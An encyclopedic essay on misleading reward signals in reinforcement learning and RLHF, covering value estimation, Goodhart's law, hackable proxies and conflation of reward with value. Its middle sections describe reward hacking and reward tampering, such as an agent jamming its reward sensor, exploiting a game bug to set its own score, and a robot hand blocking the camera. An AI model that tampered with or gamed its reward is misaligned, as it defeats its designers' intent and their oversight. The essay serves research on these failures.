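# Misleading Learned Reward Signals and Robust Value Learning in Artificial Agents

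## Reward, value and what they are meant to track

Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. The reward stands in for what designers care about, such as a tidy office, a won game or a helpful answer, and should rise as the agent gets closer to that goal. A reward signal is misleading when it rises but the agent is getting no closer. Such a signal may work well throughout training and fail only later, once the agent has become more capable or has moved to a new environment. Researchers have compared this failure to drug addiction and to human appetites that evolved when food was scarce. They have also proposed several methods for learning more reliable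 signals.

### From an objective to an action

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the running example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Suppose its designers' intended objective is an office free of cans. They write a reward function that gives +1 for each can the robot picks up and −3 each time its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot learns a value function from experience, which estimates how much reward it can expect to collect from a given situation onwards. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, then steers it towards situations of high value.

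The usual formalism for all this is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state *s* (for the robot, whether its battery is high or low) and takes an action *a* (search for cans, wait, or go and recharge). It then receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new state *s′*. The probabilities of *r* and *s′* depend only on *s* and *a*, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent maximises is the expected discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

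$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eleventh step adds about 0.35 to the return. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy.

Reward and value can differ within a single task. In a small grid from the same chapter, an agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One cell gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot next to the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a better spot.

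The measure of how badly things have gone is regret. Write R* for the true reward, the one that expresses the intended objective, and J*(π) for the expected return of policy π when R* does the scoring. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi') - J^*(\pi).$$

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step version of this, in which the policy picks the action that a learned reward ranks highest, and the unknown true reward determines how good that choice is.

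The can robot shows why the scoring has to use R*. Suppose the office holds ten cans and there is no discounting. A robot that picks up all ten scores 10 on both the reward function and the true measure, which is the number of cans removed from the office. Another robot picks up five cans, then tips them back onto the floor and collects them again three times. It scores 20 on the reward function but leaves five cans in the office, so its regret is 5. The agent learned correctly from the reward function, but the reward function did not match the objective.

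Errors can also enter between the reward function and the value function. The agent has to estimate value from limited experience, and a state it has rarely visited may look far better than it is. Even with a decent value function, the agent may still learn a poor policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* for agents that learn from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. They combined several methods of estimating value with several methods of extracting a policy from the estimates. One extraction method copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to the good ones. Another pushes the policy directly towards high estimated value and penalises it for straying far from the recorded behaviour. The direct method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated running cheetah, with the same method of estimating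 value, the copying method scored 78 and the direct method 131.

All of these errors lead to regret, but they need different remedies, and bad behaviour alone does not reveal which error caused it. More data and better optimisation tend to shrink errors in the value function and the policy. They would not fix the robot that tips out its bin, because its error is in the reward, and they would make it tip out the bin faster.

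### How value moves back from a reward to its cue

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate value by correcting one guess with a slightly later one. When the agent leaves state *s*, receives *r* and arrives in *s′*, it computes the temporal-difference error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and shifts its estimate for *s* by a fraction α of that error, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. A positive δ means that things turned out better than V(s) predicted.

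In an example task with two steps, a light comes on, then a hatch opens, then the agent gets food worth 1 and the trial ends. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with every value starting at zero. On the first trial, the move from light to hatch brings no reward and leads to a state with an estimated value of zero, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The move from hatch to food gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(hatch) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, V(hatch) is already 0.5 when the agent moves from light to hatch, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(light) rises to 0.225.

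| Trial | δ from light to hatch | V(light) afterwards | δ from hatch to food | V(hatch) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| after many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The light itself gives no reward, but it ends up with a value of 0.9. By then the food is expected and produces no error. If the light comes on without warning after a long wait, the value of waiting stays near zero and the error now occurs at the light, where δ is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) describes the same shift in animals. Bursts of the brain chemical dopamine at first follow an unexpected reward, but after learning they follow the cue for it. This is a large part of why many neuroscientists think the bursts carry δ. In Redish's model of addiction, drugs add an amount to δ that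 learning can never cancel.

The same arithmetic shows how a value function becomes outdated. Suppose the designers decide, after training, that the food is worthless and set its reward to 0. On the next trial, the move from light to hatch gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the light keeps its value. Only the hatch loses value, falling from 1 to 0.5. The light drops to 0.675 one trial later. Over a chain of twenty steps, the correction would take correspondingly longer to reach the start, and in the meantime the agent would keep heading for a cue that leads only to worthless food.

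### Where the reward comes from

Many rewards are written by hand. This works well when the goal is already a number or a clear event, such as winning at chess, but even then the reward is easy to get wrong. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. The chapter also poses a puzzle about a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favor faster escapes.

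Evolution produced the rewards that animals learn from. Animals cannot observe their own lifetime reproductive success, so they cannot learn from it directly. Instead, they inherited internal signals, such as hunger and pain, that correlated with reproductive success in their ancestors' environments. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) summarises formal work on which reward function would serve such an animal best.

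Rewards can also be learned from people, which suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. This kind of reward matters most for current language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensor readings. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. Then they fitted a reward model, a neural network that assigns a predicted reward to each moment, to the answers.

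The fit needs an assumption about how rewards turn into answers. Let R̂(1) and R̂(2) be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The logistic model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(1)}}{e^{\hat R(1)} + e^{\hat R(2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(1) - \hat R(2))}}.$$

Chess ratings convert score differences into probabilities in the same way. Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores clip 1 two points higher than clip 2 and the person prefers clip 1, the penalty is about 0.13. If the person prefers clip 2, it is about 2.1, and the training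 step moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because raters make mistakes even when the gap in scores is very large.

The fitted model then replaces the environment's reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. In these experiments, the policy produced new clips, people compared some of them, and the policy trained on the updated reward model, all at the same time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

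The same recipe for language models goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard pipeline. The prompt *x* is the state and the whole response *y* is the action. Developers first fine-tune the model on good responses that people have written, then fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses, and then train the policy to maximise

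$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model it started as, and τ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without this term, the policy may drift away from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving at the task.

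The logistic formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a term that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged. Only errors in the gaps between responses to the same prompt cause regret. A policy that picks the higher-scoring of two responses can lose at most the model's error in the gap between them.

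### Two meanings of "value learning"

Park and colleagues ask whether value learning is the bottleneck, and by value learning they mean estimating a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. The reward is already fixed, so the estimate can be right or wrong about it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, uses the phrase for the problem of how a machine could learn what its operators want and come to act on it. In that sense, the machine has to find the reward function itself. One attempt at this is to learn a reward from comparisons. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour by assuming that they pursue those goals fairly effectively. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that behaviour alone is too narrow a basis, and that a system should also infer some human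 values from other human values.

An agent can learn one kind of value perfectly and fail to learn the other. For example, the can robot that empties its own bin has an excellent value function but has learned nothing about what people want. Sotala suggests that the two may be connected in humans. In his preliminary definition, human values are concepts that the brain has tagged with good or bad feeling because of the rewards that came with them in the past, so they encode the brain's own value function. If this is right, a machine that learns what people want is partly learning estimates that a brain built up by something like the light-and-hatch process, including estimates that are out of date.

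### Distribution shift

An agent learns any reward model, value function or policy from some range of situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. Formally, the probability of meeting a state, or a state-action pair, differs between the two periods.

Soares retells an old machine learning parable about a classifier that learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back for testing but badly on new ones. The pictures of empty woods came from a sunny day and the pictures of tanks from a cloudy one, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. The held-back pictures could not reveal the mistake because they came from the same two days.

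An agent can also cause a shift itself, because a change in its policy changes the states it visits. Suppose a reward model is exactly right in 99% of training situations and overrates the remaining 1% by five points. Its average error in training is only 0.05 points. Maximising this reward favours policies that reach the overrated situations more often. If those situations come to make up half of the agent's experience, the average error rises to 2.5 points, even though the reward model has not changed.

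This problem is especially serious for agents that learn from stored data, because they cannot test their estimates by collecting more. Park and colleagues note that the mismatch between the stored behaviour and the new policy, if left unhandled, can lead to catastrophic overestimates of value. In their experiments, much of the remaining trouble lay in the policy, which was often close to the best possible in the kinds of states the data contained but went wrong in unfamiliar ones. The regret bounds of Lee and colleagues also depend on what the data contain. They require coverage, meaning roughly that the data must at least occasionally include the actions a good policy would take. Where the training system can still ask people for feedback, it can gather new data as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training and found that this stopped the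 agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

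## What it means for a reward signal to mislead

Whether a reward signal misleads depends on the signal, the target it stands in for, the environment, and how hard the agent optimises. Sweetness is a fair guide to nourishment for an animal that eats wild fruit, but a poor one if the animal has access to sweets. It can fail in the wild too, if the animal searches long enough to find a rare berry that is sweet but has no nutritional value.

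### The reward gap

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines the reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a).$$

A positive gap means that the proxy overrates an action. Singha averages the size of the gap over the states and actions that the policy visits, and a short derivation shows why the visits matter. Let G(π) be the total gap an agent can expect to meet when it follows policy π, discounted like any other return. The proxy return of π is then J*(π) + G(π). Let π̂ be the policy with the highest proxy return and π* the truly best policy. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the proxy, J*(π̂) + G(π̂) is at least J*(π*) + G(π*), and rearranging gives

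$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le G(\hat\pi) - G(\pi^*).$$

The training data do not appear in this bound, so a small average gap over them is reassuring only if they resemble what π̂ and π* visit. A constant error cancels out of the bound, as it does in comparisons between responses, but it is still included in Singha's measure.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to show how optimisation can exploit a judge's errors even when they are small on average. In one choice of settings, a language model gives bad outputs one time in 1,000, and an automated judge scores them one point above good outputs when they should score one point below them. On the model's outputs before this training, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training against the judge multiplies each output's probability by e raised to β times its score, then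 rescales, where β is the strength of optimisation. The trained model gives bad outputs 0.3% of the time at β = 1, about half the time at β = 7, and about 96% of the time at β = 10.

Checking more ordinary outputs is an inefficient remedy. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs and each expert label corrects the judge only on the output it labels. By their theorem, a model trained at β = 10 would, with 95% probability, still give bad outputs more than 70% of the time even after 70,000 labels on ordinary outputs. About 1,500 labels can be enough if the developers choose outputs that optimisation might favour. A real judge would probably generalise from one label to similar outputs, so the difference should be smaller in practice.

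### A sweet food

In a simple example, an agent picks one food and gets a reward equal to its sweetness, while its designers care about nourishment. Four natural foods have sweetness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each has nourishment equal to its sweetness, so the gap between reward and nourishment is zero. The agent picks the food with sweetness 4, which is also the most nourishing, so its regret is zero. No test on natural foods could distinguish this reward from a reward for nourishment.

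If we add a new food with sweetness 10 and nourishment −2, the agent picks it and incurs a regret of 4 − (−2) = 6. The gap for this food is 12, so the bound above allows a regret of up to 12. The actual regret is 6 points lower because the new food is 6 points sweeter than the old favourite.

The same reward can fail without any change in the environment. Suppose the four natural foods are equally common, but one food in 1,000 has always been a fifth kind, with sweetness 8 and nourishment 0. The agent samples some number of foods and eats the sweetest.

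| Foods sampled | Chance of finding the rare food | Average sweetness | Average nourishment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2% | 4.08 | 3.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.38 | 3.62 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.53 | 1.47 | 2.53 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 7.97 | 0.03 | 3.97 |

A small amount of search helps a lot, because the agent nearly always finds the best natural food and seldom the bad one. With more search, the chosen food keeps getting sweeter while its nourishment falls to almost nothing. The average gap between sweetness and nourishment over randomly drawn foods is 0.008 however much the agent searches.

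Developers use the same procedure on language models and call it best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on the procedure's regret that has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N because more draws make a good answer more likely, while the other grows with the square root of N because more draws also reach rare answers that the reward model misjudges. They also constructed cases in which regret does grow at about that rate. The best N is somewhere in between, but Huang and colleagues point out that developers may have no way to find it, since it can differ from prompt to prompt.

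### Four sources of change

The new food and the longer search are two ways a reliable signal can become misleading. It can also become misleading when the agent learns more or when people change what they want.

The most familiar case is a reward signal that misleads an agent in new surroundings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change between training and use, or during use: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how the reward arises. No single method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and experiments they examined. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of shift.

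A shift can also come from the agent's own optimisation. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish this from changes in the environment, because ordinary policy updates are enough to produce it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation in language models to this kind of shift, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs but then scores a policy that drifts increasingly far from them.

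An agent can also physically change its world. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to chop trees on a small grid where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping more was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The reward was correct throughout, but by clearing the trees the agent had made its past experience a bad guide.

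An agent can find new options by learning more about the world, as well as by searching for longer. For example, an agent that learns some chemistry might work out how to boil fruit it already has down to a syrup of sweetness 10, without sampling any more foods. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, a better model usually reduces mistakes in new situations, but if the reward used in planning is biased, the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

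Finally, a reward signal can mislead when the target changes but the signal does not. Suppose the person the agent feeds falls ill, and the four natural foods are now worth 1, 2, −1 and −3 to them. The agent still picks the sweetest, with a regret of 5. This change is especially hard for the agent to detect because it meets the same foods and gets the same rewards as before, so somebody has to tell it or change the reward.

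### Where the fault can lie

The faults these changes expose can be in different parts of the system. The food example can go wrong in at least four places.

| Failure | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The designers wrote a rule that ranks outcomes wrongly | The designers reward sweetness |
| Learned reward that generalises badly | The reward model fits its training data and misjudges new cases | A reward model fitted to ratings of natural foods gives the new food 10 |
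| Policy that generalises badly | The reward is right, but the behaviour learned from it is wrong in new cases | The agent gets −2 for the new food and keeps eating it, because sweet foods paid off in training |
| Tampered signal | The agent interferes with the process that produces its reward | The agent jams the sensor so that it reads 10 for any food |

The agent eats the new food in each of the top three cases, but developers can use the reward record to help tell them apart. If the bad behaviour scored badly, the policy is at fault. If it scored well, either the reward is at fault or the agent has tampered with it, and the developers have to check whether the reward process still runs as they built it.

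Shah and colleagues describe a clear case of a policy at fault. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties. It still steered skilfully round obstacles, so they count this as goal misgeneralization, like the agent in the game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they call a failure of capability. This did less damage because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero, while the agent that followed the wrong expert scored well below zero.

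*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways a learned reward can go wrong. In the first, a robot watches people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The data fit both rules, and the robot learned the wrong one. In the second, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush gives an arbitrary score to modelling clay, which the robot has never seen. *GIFT* calls the coffee case misspecification, but the table lists it under learned rewards because nobody wrote the laptop rule down and more varied demonstrations could have ruled it out.

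*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of tampering. It distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. An agent tampers if it changes the function that computes the reward or corrupts the information going into that function. This definition excludes "gaming", in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward without interfering with the process that produces it.

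Other authors classify reward tampering differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the distinction between tampering and gaming imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state records its effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization, and adds that one agent can have both a misspecified goal and a misgeneralized one.

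### Borderline cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

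This is a misspecified reward. The score counter worked properly, and the circling did earn the points. The environment wasn't new either, since the lagoon had always been part of the course. The agent's optimisation exposed a flaw that human players had not exposed, presumably because they wanted to win the race.

DeepMind (2020) interprets the case as reward shaping, where designers add intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if the agent gains reward for making progress and loses the same amount for undoing it, so that going round in a circle yields no net reward. Targets that reappear and give reward again break this rule. But OpenAI reports that the game did not directly reward progress round the course, so the targets were the reward itself rather than an addition to a sound one.

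Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could use this bug to set its own score and, like the boat, it would only be making moves in the game. Unlike the boat, though, it would be changing the program that computes the score. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering because the designers had assumed that program would stay as written.

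A failure involving a robot hand is harder to classify. The hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. If the designers assumed a clear camera view, the robot corrupted the reward's input, which is tampering. If the reward model was supposed to handle any position of the hand, it generalised badly. If the human raters were also fooled, the reward model learned what they taught it, and the fault lies in asking people to judge from one camera. The event is the same on all three readings, so the label means little unless developers state their assumptions.

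Sometimes the flaw is in the environment rather than the reward. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour. They distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, though they describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. The distinction still matters for repairs because a better reward for running would not fix the bug in the simulator.

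### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

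*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. A coach who picks basketball players on height alone gets decent players but not the best, because height tracks skill imperfectly. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leaves the range where the correlation held, as with a food of sweetness 10. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the proxy, like a grocer who sugars stale fruit.

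El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure of a goal is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, where very large errors are not vanishingly rare, favour the strong law.

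Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often the law holds. They generated small simulated worlds with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, some similar and some very different, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Designers do not pick proxies at random, so this figure does not estimate how often the fall occurs in real projects, but it shows that the fall is common and far from inevitable.

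They also explain this geometrically. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than a right angle, both rewards rise at first. When the point reaches a face, it cannot continue straight, so it moves along the face. This new direction still increases the proxy reward but may decrease the true reward.

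### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe however an agent optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$\hat J(\pi) < \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi'),$$

where Ĵ is the expected return under the proxy. Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement and makes things worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

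In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

That robot either cleans a room or does not. If an agent can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the condition for two rewards to be unhackable is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues proved that the rewards must then rank all policies identically, or one of them must be indifferent between all policies. (The paper's abstract mentions only indifference, but the theorem allows for either.) For example, suppose three foods have nourishment 0, 1 and 4 and sweetness 0, 3 and 4. Both measures put the foods in the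 same order. But an agent that tosses a coin between the worst and the best food gets an average of 2 of each, while one that always eats the middle food gets more sweetness (3) and less nourishment (1). When options can be mixed, the sizes of the differences between them matter as well as their order, so a proxy that gets the sizes wrong will misrank some mixture.

The result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, but not when it is restricted to a finite list of policies. With a finite list, every true reward has some useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It makes no assumption about how optimisation proceeds.

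Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem shows that any imperfect learned reward is hackable, but it doesn't show that optimizing one is unsafe. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the two differ only slightly or no training run would ever move from one to the other. The definition also counts excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, although they admit that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They also acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, which is consistent with the 19.3% that Karwowski and colleagues found. Skalse and colleagues' more cautious advice, to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and then test the policy before deploying it, is easier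 to accept.

Later definitions are based on how badly optimisation turns out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that regret cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one, and propose comparing the agent with having no agent at all. Suppose that nobody eats without the agent, and that this outcome is worth 0. An agent that picks the food with nourishment 1 has a regret of 3 but still does some good. Picking the rare food gives a regret of 4 and does neither good nor harm. Picking the new food gives a regret of 6 and leaves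 the eater worse off than eating nothing. To grade the harm, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. This is usually far below the value of deploying no agent, since people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. The closer an agent brings things to that lower point, the more catastrophic its performance. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but brings things only slightly closer to that point.

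## Learned rewards that mistake means for ends

Almost any imperfect learned reward misranks some pair of policies, but how much this matters depends on the reward's errors. One kind of error arises because people often choose an option for what it leads to. A reward model fitted to their choices can then assign the value of the benefits they expected later to the option itself.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but believe vegetables are healthier. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. If it wrongly concludes that Alice wants vegetables for their own sake, it will keep serving them even if they turn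 out to do nothing for her health.

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. The corresponding distinction in reinforcement learning is between reward and value. In the earlier task with a hatch and food, the light had a value of 0.9 but no reward. A reward model that gave the light a reward of 0.9 would encourage an agent to keep switching it on whether or not food followed, much as people can come to find subgoals rewarding in themselves.

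### A mixture of reward and value

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. A proxy R̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1,

$$c\hat R + k = (1-\beta)R^* + \beta V^*.$$

Here V* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is pure value. The definition includes c and k because rescaling or shifting a reward does not change how it ranks policies in a task that never ends. Performance in such a task is the average reward per step, and the value of a state is the total by which later rewards exceed or fall short of the best possible average.

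Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to move from the common state reaches the intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise remains there. A move from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state.

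Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average, of which 100 are in the common state. The trip earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, earning −1 a step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives +1 at the intermediate state. Under the proxy, staying there earns 1 per step, while round trips earn 21/102, or about 0.21, per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at that state would have the same effect.

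This proxy has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the goal has a value of 19.8. The intermediate state has a value of 18.6 because it is one step from the goal, and even a small share of that value outweighs the state's true reward of −1.

| Degree of conflation β | Proxy reward per step, staying | Proxy reward per step, round trips | What the agent does | True reward per step |
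|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | Round trips | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Round trips | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | Stays | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stays | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stays | −1 |

The agent goes from the best policy to the worst at a β of about 0.06, with nothing in between to warn its designers.

The paper's first theorem generalises this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the proxy's best policy earns −1 a step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem fixes the degree of conflation first and then picks an environment that is sensitive to it. In any one environment, a sufficiently slight conflation is harmless. When M is large and ε small, the threshold for harm is roughly ε + 1/M, so it depends heavily on how rarely the agent can reach the goal. If the wait in the common state lasted 2 steps on average instead of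 100, β would have to exceed about 0.63 before the agent got stuck.

### How comparisons produce the mixture

The other two theorems concern where such a proxy might come from. They use a model of choice from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, in which a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T).$$

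The standard reward model leaves out the last term. It assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the clips.

The second theorem applies when developers fit the standard model to answers that really follow this score. It assumes unlimited data, logistic answers, and comparisons between single steps that start in the same state and together link all the states. The learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, which is the maximum degree of conflation. The two clips share a first state, so that state's reward cancels, and the person's answer depends only on the values of the two end states. The reward model can match the answers only by treating those values as rewards. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this for whatever values the person assigns to states, so false beliefs about which states lead to which affect the learned reward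 in the same way as true ones.

According to the third theorem, an agent that maximises such a reward in the three-state example earns −1 a step whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100 that threshold is only about 1.01, so the goal need not be especially valuable for this to happen. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since the data are already unlimited and the mistake is in the assumption about how people answer. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, which they say leads to severe misalignment, but their theorems do not cover that case.

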